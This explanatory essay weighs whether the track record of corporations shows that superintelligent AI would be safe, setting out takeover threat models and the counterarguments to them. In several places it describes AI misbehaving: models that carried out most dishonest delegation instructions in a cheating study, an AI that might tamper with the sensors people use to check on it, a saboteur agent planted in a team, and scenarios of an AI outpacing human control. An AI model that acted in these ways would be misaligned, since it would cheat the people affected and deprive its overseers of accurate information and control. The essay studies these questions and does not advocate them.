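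He doesn't think anyone has established the third claim for AI either. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, in that people wouldn't want it to have that goal, but it wouldn't be dangerous. He grants that designers often reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent that lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that such mistakes will grow into a willingness to sacrifice humanity. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

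That last piece of evidence is weak. A chatbot's answer shows that it can recognize what people would object to, but it might not act on that knowledge, as in Scott Alexander's example of Facebook.

Another missing step is a reason to expect that an AI would gain from harming people. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), earlier economic work on existential risk assumed that a misaligned superintelligence would do harm, without considering its incentives. The article starts from governments that prey on weaker subjects and examines when a much stronger AI would trade with humans instead of stealing from them. It assumes the AI is so strong that no third party could enforce a contract against it. This is a harder test than any ordinary company faces, since courts can usually enforce a company's contracts. If trading remained profitable even then, great power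 alone wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe.

To repair the argument, someone would therefore have to show that AI systems will pursue their goals more relentlessly than companies do, that those goals will conflict with human survival and not just with human convenience, and that AI will become strong enough for takeover to be a better plan than working within the rules. These are all matters of degree. In its 2024 version, AI Impacts also calls the whole question quantitative, and says it depends on things such as how much badly motivated AI there is, how much smarter it is than everyone else and how few resources it needs to cause destruction. Repairing the argument also requires showing that whatever restrains companies won't restrain AI, which means explaining what does restrain companies.

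### Whether AI can outgrow its rivals

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein soon supplied one of the missing premises in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), arguing that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains relatively few humans, so there is little reason to expect it to threaten all the others. It might become dangerous if its members were extremely well coordinated, but they only partly share values and lose a great deal through poor coordination. Groups of humans therefore can't scale up their abilities as far as AI systems can.

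Jenner and Treutlein also changed the main argument. Grace had asked whether AI slightly more capable than the best human could defeat everyone. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems because some things people want, such as preventing all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes tasks harder still, as when a candidate must win an election against an opponent who has a powerful AI for placing advertisements. At some point the tasks will be harder than disempowering humanity. A system that reliably does something all of humanity has failed to do must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways of doing it, and many of those ways will include gathering resources or manipulating people.

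This meets Grace's demand, because it names a condition that AI would satisfy and corporations don't. It also makes the argument depend on a forecast. One reader of the response objected that the capability needed for takeover will rise as humanity gets better at controlling AI and perhaps uses some AI systems to restrain others. The reader compared AI to soldiers. Only 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, but no single soldier today could take over even a small city, despite having far better weapons than they had, because everybody else has better weapons too and most soldiers don't want to seize power.

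The soldier comparison works only if defenders improve as fast as attackers, and the reply to the reader was that AI will probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. The reader also observed that companies already trick people now and then, but that life in a modern capitalist economy is much better than life in the Stone Age. The reply was that pursuing a proxy harder may improve matters for a long while and then begin to make them worse, as it did on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary website. If so, a good corporate record up to now is what we would expect to see before matters begin to get worse.

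Jenner and Treutlein thought economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but far more slowly than AI gains capability. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace suggested a similar idea as one possible answer to her own argument. Corporations may really be taking over the world and destroying humanity, but slowly, and they haven't finished. AI could then speed them up by giving them much more thinking to use for finding loopholes. Anyone who accepts this answer can no longer use corporations as a reassuring counterexample to the argument about AI, but a slow catastrophe that hasn't happened yet isn't evidence that the argument is right.

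A later argument uses the comparison with corporations to suggest that people can correct problems with AI as it grows more powerful. The founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, made this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The main problem the book raises is that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues answered that there is a wide range in between, and that Microsoft is somewhere in the middle. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft off like a tool, but it can't easily take over the world either. They argued that AI systems will pass through the same range, where people will be able to notice and correct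 problems.

Microsoft shows that the middle exists, but not how long AI would stay there, since Microsoft has been a large company for decades and has never looked likely to grow beyond it. Problems may also be harder to notice than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Jenner and Treutlein worried that an AI could interfere with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything appears fine. They thought this would probably cause the ordinary cycle of testing and repair to break down too soon.

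The economist Glen Weyl made a broader comparison in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things no human can do alone. But he thinks digital systems become dangerous when their builders separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that keeps them stable. His comparison therefore reassures only about AI whose builders keep it connected to people. This condition is close to the first defence Grace listed, that humans inside a corporation can rein it in.

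### Governments as the comparison

Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the most powerful AI systems would be the most dangerous ones, then the most powerful human organizations should also be the most dangerous of their kind, so a fair test has to include them.

The record of governments is less comforting. They have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people and caused disasters. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever, but new technology could plausibly change either fact. The person who made this reply thought it was unclear whether the history of governments supports the argument about AI or counts against it.

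Companies may also owe some of their good record to governments. No government would let a large company keep its own nuclear arsenal, and some companies might have kept one if they could. The most powerful governments may also hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. If so, the corporate record shows how goal-seekers behave when something stronger restrains them, and there might be nothing stronger to restrain a superintelligence.

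The forum post *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* repeated the objection about corporations. One commenter thought it obvious that some corporations could pose an existential risk if left unchecked, but couldn't give a meaningful probability when asked.

Nuclear weapons are an imperfect match for the argument, though. Governments knew what the weapons would do when they built them, and the danger comes more from conflict between states than from one state finding a bizarre way to satisfy a badly written goal. The weapons are strong evidence against the idea that humanity keeps its powerful organizations safely under control, but much weaker evidence about edge instantiation. A comparison with governments also changes what counts as a goal, because a government is supposed to look after its citizens, whereas a company mainly answers to its owners.

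### How much a clean record proves

Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that corporations have had the same chance p of causing a global catastrophe in every year, that the years are independent, and that 100 years have passed without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest risk that the record fails to exclude at the 95% level is the one that would produce a clean century only 5% of the time:

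(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

So the record is compatible with a risk of up to about 3% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe in the next century would be about 95% likely. Even four hundred years without a catastrophe, reaching back to the early trading companies, would only lower the limit to about 0.75% a year. Those early companies also had such limited technology that they are not much of a guide to what a modern corporation could do.

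A yearly risk of 3% may be unlikely even if the record can't exclude it. Someone who starts out thinking that yearly risks of 3% and 0.1% are equally plausible should, after a century without a catastrophe, favour the lower figure by about 19 to 1. If the choice is between 1% and 0.1%, the same century gives odds of only about 2.5 to 1. A clean record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk but does little to distinguish moderate risks from small ones. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

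Counting company-years instead of years does not lower the limit for the world as a whole. A thousand large companies over 100 years make 100,000 company-years, so the limit for any one company falls to about 0.003% a year, but the limit for all thousand together is again about 3%.

The record may also be incomplete, since corporations are building the most advanced AI. One of Grace's readers remarked that if that AI causes a catastrophe, somebody who had warned against inventing the corporation 500 years ago would turn out to have been right. The remark can't be used as evidence that AI is dangerous, because it assumes that AI is dangerous, but it shows that the safety of corporations and the safety of AI are connected.

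A more basic difficulty is that only survivors can examine the record. If a corporation had wiped out humanity in 1970, nobody would be here to count it, so any observer will find no extinctions in the record, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers dispute how much this weakens the evidence, but it makes the odds above too generous for catastrophes that leave nobody alive.

Smaller failures don't have this problem, because most people survive them and can record them. Suppose disasters that kill a tenth of humanity are ten times as common as disasters that kill everyone. If corporations had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, they would have a 10% chance of causing a smaller disaster, and the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 1 in 38,000. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but for most hazards small accidents outnumber large ones, so the absence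 of corporate disasters on that scale is much better evidence than the absence of extinction. The inference is weaker for AI, because an AI that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to defeat humans, leaving few smaller failures to count beforehand.

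## The view that AI would lack what restrains corporations

A third group of writers accepts that corporations haven't destroyed the world but thinks this has little bearing on AI, because much of what restrains companies is weakness that an AI might not have. Yudkowsky gave the fullest account in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He pointed out that companies consist of people, who may balk at extreme plans, want different things and fear prison. A company thinks no faster than its employees, combines their strategic sense badly and can't redesign their brains. It also faces rivals of equal strength.

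Grace had asked for conditions that AI would meet and corporations don't, and these are candidates. But Yudkowsky was comparing companies with a hypothetical machine, the paperclip maximizer, so his claims about it were forecasts. By late 2026, AI systems are capable enough that some of those forecasts can be checked against them.

### Work that a crowd can share

Yudkowsky asked which of the abilities that would make a machine dangerous companies fully have. Companies are far better than any individual at work that thousands of people can do side by side. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Companies do not have the same advantage in strategy. He imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player and play at that level, but not much higher, so it would lose to the world champion.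 He also cited Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against a worldwide team on the internet. One game is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky thought corporate strategy was more like Go than like airliner design. Companies often seem less astute than their chief executives, and an outsider can often think of a better plan than the one a company is following.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the book's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but faster, a collective one combines many smaller minds, and a quality one can do thinking that humans can't do in practice. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, places companies nearest the collective kind. Companies can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and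 ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued that adding specialists lets a team cover more subjects, but that on each subject the team is still only as good as its best specialist. A rocket company, for example, can hire one person who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics, and together they know more than any single engineer could, but the company's knowledge of engines is still limited to what its best engine specialist knows.

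### The best of a thousand ideas

Some problems don't divide into specialities. A company that needs a clever strategy can still ask everyone for a suggestion and keep the best one, and Miles simulated how much this helps. He treated the quality of a person's idea as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Most ideas then score somewhere near 100, and a very good day might produce a 130. If n people each offer one idea, the expected score of the best is

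100 + 20 × m(n),

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways to compute this number, gives 0.564 for two draws and 2.508 for a hundred. For larger groups there is a good approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

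m(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴,

which comes to 3.24 for a thousand. The results don't match the figures Miles read out.

| Number of ideas | Expected best, deviation 20 | Expected best, deviation 10 | Miles's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 106 | about 107 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 | about 135 |
| 10 billion | 229 | 164 | none |

His three figures imply standard deviations of about 12, 10 and 11, so the simulation he ran probably differed slightly from the one he described. With the standard deviation he stated, a hundred people beat one person by 50%, twice the advantage he reported.

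The error doesn't affect his main point that the gains shrink as more people are added. Going from a hundred people to a thousand raises the best idea by 0.73 standard deviations, but going from a thousand to ten thousand adds only 0.61. A company would need about two million people to double the advantage that a hundred have over one, whatever the size of the standard deviation. The best idea from ten billion people, more than are alive, would be less than twice as far above average as the best from a thousand.

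Miles thought even this estimate was too generous to companies, for two reasons. First, people who share an education and an employer tend to have similar ideas. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the gain from a thousand people falls by a factor of √0.5, and the expected best is 146 instead of 165. Second, someone has to recognize the best idea. If the managers' ratings of ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' real quality, and their errors also follow a bell curve, the gain halves however many people the company hires. With a thousand people, the chosen idea scores about 132.

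The calculation changes if the source of the ideas improves. If the average idea rises from 100 to 120, the expected best of a thousand draws is 185, which would otherwise take about 50,000 people. If the average stays at 100 but ideas become more varied, with a standard deviation of 40, the expected best is about 230, which would otherwise take ten billion people. Companies can raise the average a little by hiring and training, whereas AI developers can replace the system that produces the ideas.

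Miles went further and said that a team of people will never have an idea that no human could have, while a general AI has no such limit. The claim about teams is true by definition. But the bell curve in the simulation has no maximum, so the simulation shows only that very good ideas are rare. It can't show how hard it is to build a machine that has them more often.

### Teams of machines

Yudkowsky says a paperclip maximizer could avoid the difficulties of a committee in two ways. It could grow into a single larger mind, whose parts communicate far more than people can through speech, or it could run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Such cooperation between copies has not happened so far.

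Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four AI models exercises that psychologists use on human groups. In one, the team has survived a crash on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their usefulness. One model received the experts' reasoning about the items. The models talked for four rounds and then voted, and their answers were substantially worse than the informed model's answers when it worked alone. Telling the team which member was the expert helped only modestly. Human groups in earlier studies usually matched their expert once they knew who it was, but the models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams did worse. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, mixed teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member.

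Some of these teams consisted of four copies of one model with no conflicting aims, so copying a mind doesn't by itself produce good coordination. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable may make them compromise too much, in which case different training might fix the problem. The Moon exercise also used small, cheap models that are now well out of date.

The pattern on larger jobs resembles the one Yudkowsky described for companies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams in 260 set-ups, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing power the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to lose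 their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. Because the teams had to share a fixed amount of computing power, an AI company willing to pay for more might get better results. But some of the trouble arises because agents' messages leave out much of what each agent knows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) adds that AI teams face problems long familiar in computer networks, including slow members that hold up the rest and members that make conflicting changes.

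Poor pooling is therefore a weakness that today's AI shares with companies. The benefits of the alternative, a more capable single model, are easier to observe. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, more capable models consistently did better, alone or in teams.

### Recognizing a good idea

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to a commentator. Miles used the move to illustrate that a company can use only ideas its decision-makers can recognize as good. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested it, the managers would almost certainly have turned it down.

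Google did get past this limit, however, by letting its program AlphaGo choose the moves, including move 37. To keep the comparison simple, Miles had assumed that companies don't use AI, so the limit he described applies to companies where people make the decisions.

Mathematics now has a much larger example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported the next day that all 175,187 files had passed, and that a second, independently written checking program had found no errors in what the theorems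 depended on. His guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still assumed thirteen statements without proof, so a computer had checked the proof before people could follow it.

For this kind of problem, AI can already find things that humans had missed, and people can use them without first understanding why they are right. Alpöge steered the early work, but by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end. People also had to check that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, because the computer would also have accepted a correct proof of a subtly different statement.

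Most of what companies do cannot be checked this way. No program can certify a marketing plan or a takeover bid before anyone tries it, so an AI adviser with an excellent strategy that nobody understood would still have to persuade a manager. Yudkowsky's prediction that a superintelligence would use tactics no human had imagined remains a forecast, except in fields where a machine can easily test an answer. But managers' lack of understanding protects people only while managers insist on approving each decision, and a company that trusts its AI enough may stop requiring their approval.

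### Speed

Miles distinguished two kinds of speed: throughput, which is how much work gets done in a given time, and latency, which is how long one piece of work takes. A disk full of data sent by post has high throughput but also high latency, because the first bit takes days to arrive. A dial-up internet connection has low throughput and low latency. Companies, like the posted disk, are high in both. A thousand people can quickly add up an enormous list of numbers by taking a section each, but they can't speed up a simulation in which every second depends on the one before. He thought this made companies easier to control, because they react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up.

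AI's advantage here is already visible. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after its release and a much longer one the day after that. A team of mathematicians could have divided up the writing, but each would first have had to read the proof at human speed.

An AI's speed advantage shrinks when it has to wait for something else. A company's AI may write a contract in a minute and then wait three weeks for a lawyer, a supplier or a laboratory test. If governments could always count on such delays, an AI would be like a company that works somewhat faster. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to act before people could react, which would require plans that avoid most of the waiting. Nobody has observed an AI doing this on a large scale, although purely digital work, such as trading or breaking into computers, already involves very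 little waiting.

### People who say no

Yudkowsky conceded that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but argued that their employees were still human and might object to being turned into paperclips. He could imagine a board of directors manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that turned everything, including the board, into paperclips, but he thought companies rarely act in unison against the personal interests of every director, employee and shareholder.

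One reader of Slate Star Codex argued that a corporation is a better model of an AI's motives than a human mind is, because neither corporations nor computers have emotions. According to Yudkowsky, however, a corporation can draw on its employees' emotions, including fear and disgust.

Law reinforces this reluctance. A chief executive who breaks the law for the company may go to prison, even if the company gains. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive murdered. Most of the benefit would go to shareholders and colleagues, while whoever arranged the killing would bear the greatest risk. An executive may therefore pass up a profitable crime out of self-interest.

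Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines refuse to cheat as often as people do. Participants had an agent report die rolls for them and earned up to six cents per roll, with higher reported numbers paying more. Some told the agent to cheat on every roll. In a second experiment, cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment.

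This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's point, but it concerns petty cheating. The study tested older models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers also train models much harder against serious crimes than against lying about dice. Explicit instructions not to misreport made the models more honest, especially when placed at the end of the user's request. Any claim about whether a far more capable AI would refuse to help with something catastrophic is still a forecast, and developers can at least train models to refuse.

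The study also found that using machines can weaken the restraint of the people in charge. When participants reported the dice rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for what to report, about 75% were. When they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" and leave the details to the machine, only about 15% chose complete honesty. A manager who would never tell an employee to cheat may be willing to set a profit target and not ask how the machine meets it. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people, so the danger depends on how people give instructions.

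Personal legal risk also works differently for AI, because no court can imprison a model. Courts can still punish the people who deploy a model, and its developer can retrain it or shut it down. For today's systems, legal pressure therefore moves from the employee who would have carried out the act to the employer who delegated it, and the employer may know less about what happened. A superintelligence that no longer depended on its owners would face no such pressure, but it would first have to become independent.

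Large organizations are also restrained by the number of people they need to carry out a plan. Suppose a criminal scheme needs 300 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 300 go along is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 300 copies of a single AI do the work instead, and they all make the same decision, the chance is 99%. The figures are invented and real employees influence one another, but a bad plan has fewer independent chances to fail when copies carry it out. The same uniformity would help if developers got the model right, since all 300 copies would refuse.

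The claim that AI would lack a corporation's divided aims is harder to test. Yudkowsky noted that corporations don't satisfy the conditions of the coherence theorems, mathematical results about when an agent's choices amount to maximizing a single score. Humans don't satisfy them either. He expected a paperclip maximizer to be consistent where a firm has conflicting aims, but consistency is part of his definition of one. The agents that Pappu and colleagues tested shared a task and still did it badly, so a common aim doesn't guarantee that a group will act like a single maximizer. AI companies could also give their systems many partly conflicting instructions, as employers do with staff.

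### Redesigning the thinker

A company can change its procedures but not the brains of the people who follow them. Yudkowsky noticed that few companies even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. The prices combine what the employees know. He suspected that companies avoid these markets because the results embarrass overconfident managers. When companies do try to improve how they think, he wrote, they tend to end up with more bureaucracy rather than smarter executives.

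*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges this contrast. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser's claim that organizations depend on skull-sized brains, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post replies that organizations also own warehouses full of computers. Many are already working to become more intelligent by buying more computing power, hiring analysts and paying for AI research.

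The reply is stronger now than when it appeared, because an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones closely fits the description. But it also undermines the reassurance people draw from the history of corporations. If organizations are only now becoming able to improve the minds they depend on, their past behaviour is a poor guide to the future.

Developers already make AI systems more capable by changing how the systems think, which no company could ever do to its staff. The further claim that an AI will improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, is a forecast. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought diminishing returns would prevent this, just as each processor added to a computer cluster helps less because the machines spend more of their time communicating. Another replied that diminishing returns had been normal for centuries, yet people had progressed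 so far that, compared with hunter-gatherers, "we might as well be a Singularity". Progress can still be fast when each step is harder than the last, as long as effort grows quickly enough.

### Rivals

Any company that tried to take over the world would face other companies of its size, larger alliances, governments, customers and suppliers. The people in these groups think about as fast as the company's own staff, and some are cleverer. Yudkowsky thought an AI might escape this situation. He imagined a leading project two months ahead of the next one when its AI begins to improve itself. If that AI thinks a thousand times faster than people, two months gives it the equivalent of 167 years of thought. It might then invent new technology or become so good at manipulating people that it could ignore everyone else's interests. He argued that "you don't have to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma"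 if you can take the other player apart for atoms. That game is the standard model of how rivals learn to cooperate because they will meet again.

The present situation of AI looks more like that of corporations. The models that Kim and colleagues tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar ranges of ability, and rivals, customers and governments can all use such models. This is the item on Yudkowsky's list most likely to hold for AI as well. A system that schemed against people might face other systems, nearly as capable, that were looking for such scheming.

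Such rivals would be useful only if they noticed the scheme and opposed it. Pappu and colleagues got a modestly encouraging result when they instructed one member of an AI team to sabotage the group's work. The team did almost as well as before, because its habit of compromise diluted the saboteur's advice as it had the expert's. But a clumsy saboteur in a quiz is far less capable than a superintelligence would be, and a team whose members came from the same developer might all share a fault.

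Yudkowsky's two-month example also assumes that the leading AI is limited mainly by how much thinking it can do. If it has to wait for new chips, experiments or permission to use more computers, its 167 years of thinking may bring much less than 167 years of progress. One of his examples of a decisive breakthrough was an AI solving protein folding and using the solution to build its own organisms. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately since 2020, and no AI gained power over its rivals as a result. AlphaFold was a specialized tool used by scientists, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows that the scenario requires more than solving the scientific problem.

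### The wrong comparison

Yudkowsky also accused people who call corporations superintelligences of misusing a reference class, the group of similar cases from which someone makes a prediction. One form of this misuse is the noncentral fallacy, which treats an unusual member of a category as typical. Corporations may count as superintelligent on a loose definition, but they lack most of the features that made people worry about superintelligence. Another form is reference class tennis, in which each side of an argument keeps returning to the past cases that favour its conclusion. For example, one person groups AI with corporations and predicts that life will go on, while another groups it with the arrival of humans among the other apes and predicts disaster.

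Yudkowsky's charge applies only when the differences are relevant to the question at hand, and their relevance varies. The slogan that superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations ignores all of the differences and deserves the criticism. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Grace's argument, because she had asked for such differences. Yudkowsky also said that anyone who calls corporations "the real danger", without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely, is derailing the discussion. That is fair in a debate about AI, but Kuipers and Chiang were mainly writing about corporations.

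The last difference on his list is that a paperclip maximizer wants to kill everyone who might oppose it. No company wants this, and the paperclip maximizer does only because its inventors defined it that way. The other differences could make an AI with such a goal much more dangerous than a company with the same goal, but they don't make the goal any more likely.

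## Do firms maximize profit at all?

How well the corporate record tests the danger of strong optimization depends on how close real firms come to maximizing profit, because a company that barely optimizes would be fairly mild even if strong optimization were deadly. Most people who compare companies with a dangerous AI assume that companies pursue profit hard, and disagree about what limits the damage.

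### Why a firm might fall short

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued in the 1950s that people and organizations satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. As a toy model, suppose each option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a firm accepts the first option that scores at least a. On average it examines 1/(1 − a) options and ends with a score of (1 + a)/2. If a is 0.9, it examines ten options on average and ends with an average score of 0.95. To average 0.9995, it would have to examine about a thousand. A firm that stops early therefore loses little in score, and it will seldom come across the strangest options.

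Richard Cyert and James March extended this idea to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others whose aims conflict. The coalition sets separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and attends to them at different times, without ever combining its members' aims into one score. When it misses a target, it looks for a solution, starting with options close to what it already does.

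Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave another reason firms may not maximize profit in their 1976 article on the agency problem. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full price of a grander office, but one who has sold 90% of the shares pays only ten cents of each dollar the company spends on it. The other owners can monitor the manager or tie pay to results, but both cost money, so they put up with some waste.

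A firm that satisfices or has conflicting targets is a weak optimizer. A firm with an agency problem may instead miss its maximum profit because a manager is skillfully pursuing a bonus or a reputation. Such a firm contains a strong optimizer with the wrong goal, which is roughly what AI researchers fear.

### What the law requires

In the US, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. But under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors made it in good faith, with reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. This rule gives directors much of the freedom Kuipers described to consider workers and the environment, although many people believe the law obliges directors to maximize shareholders' returns.

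People usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) for the stricter view. Henry Ford had said that he wanted to spread the benefits of his business to workers and the public. A Michigan court ordered the company to pay a large dividend but refused to stop him from expanding his factories. In 2014 the US Supreme Court remarked in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* that corporate law does not require companies to put profit above everything else.

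In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price they reasonably can. Directors also can't openly reject shareholders' benefit as a purpose, and some Delaware judges hold that it must be the ultimate aim. But no court checks whether a company has found its most profitable strategy. If companies behave like maximizers, the pressure to do so comes mainly from markets, owners and executive pay.

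### A decision with plenty of data

Testing whether a large firm maximizes profit is hard because outsiders rarely know what its other options would have earned. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, avoided this problem by studying a single decision in American football. A team has four plays to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball, either to try for three points or to send it far from its own end of the field, or it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If that attempt fails, the other team gets the ball where the play ended. Romer reasoned that these choices affect a team's profits almost entirely through its chance of winning.

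He first worked out what it is worth, in points, to have the ball at each place on the field. The value V of a situation satisfies

V = E[P + B × V′],

where P is the net number of points the team scores before the next situation, V′ is the value of that next situation to whoever then has the ball, and B is 1 if the same team still has it and −1 if the opponent does. Romer estimated these values from the first quarters of 732 National Football League (NFL) games in the 1998 to 2000 seasons. He left out later quarters because a team that is far behind, or short of time, has reason to play differently. Since teams so rarely went for it on fourth down, he used third-down plays to estimate how often they would succeed.

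Romer's analysis favoured going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them. The clearest mistakes came two yards from the opponent's goal line. A kick there is almost certain to earn three points, and a try for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of earning seven, so the two are worth about the same in immediate points. But a failed try leaves the opponent with the ball near its own goal line. Romer calculated that trying was worthwhile if it succeeded at least 18% of the time. The actual rate was about 45%, yet teams in this position kicked all nine times.

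He estimated that better fourth-down choices would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points, which amounts to slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. That is a modest loss, but teams were well placed to avoid it. Coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and every team could see what the others did.

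Later work has weakened the evidence without reversing the result. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) notes that the data rounded distances to the yard, while a coach can see whether the ball is a yard or an inch short, so earlier studies may have overstated coaches' caution. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, refitted their model to resampled historical football data and could be confident of the best choice on only 48% of fourth downs. On those clearer plays from 2018 to 2022, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% when they should have gone for it.

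The coaches may have been protecting themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) pointed out that nobody sees the first down a team would have made if it hadn't kicked, but everyone sees a failed attempt and knows whom to blame. Romer considered a related possibility, that coaches, owners or fans dislike seeing the chance of winning fall during a game. They would have to weigh such a fall about three times as heavily as an equal rise to explain some common choices. If the fans felt this way, cautious play might maximize profit. The other possibility was that coaches wanted to win but misjudged how to do it.

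Romer said time would help decide between these explanations, because better data and computing should correct a mistake but not a preference. Yam and Lopez (2019) reported in *What was lost?* that more than a decade of publicity had not raised the rate of attempts. Teams went for it on fourth down 456 times in 2004, 451 in 2014 and 766 in 2024, according to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025). The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported 837 attempts by the end of December 2025, already a record with games still to play.

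The rise suggests that much of the caution was a mistake, though teams also got better at converting their attempts, succeeding on 46% in 2014 and 57% in 2024. Analysis may also have helped coaches defend themselves against blame. When the Philadelphia Eagles' coach had to defend one of his gambles at a news conference, he cited a calculation that it had raised his team's chance of winning by 0.5%.

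### Habits that already made money

Many business decisions are habits that nobody has recently examined. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied scanner records from large US food, drug and general merchandise chains and found that most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers in some places were much more sensitive to price than in others. In an early version of their work, summarized in NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), they estimated that this cost the chains 7% to 9% of profits. In the version published in 2019, they estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year.

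Profit changes slowly near its peak, which partly explains why the loss isn't larger. Suppose an item costs a chain $1, and a 1% price rise cuts sales by about 2% in one store and 3% in another. The most profitable prices are then $2 in the first store and $1.50 in the second. If the chain charges $1.70 in both, its prices are off by about 15% and 13%, but it loses only about 3% and 4% of the profit. A firm can therefore earn close to the maximum profit while behaving quite differently from a maximizer.

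Uniform prices may also be less of a mistake than they look. A Columbia Business School study of 11 million digital camera sales, described in RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019), found that national pricing can be more profitable for a large chain, depending on its competition. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that uniform pricing varies by product, so any single estimate of the lost profit is rough.

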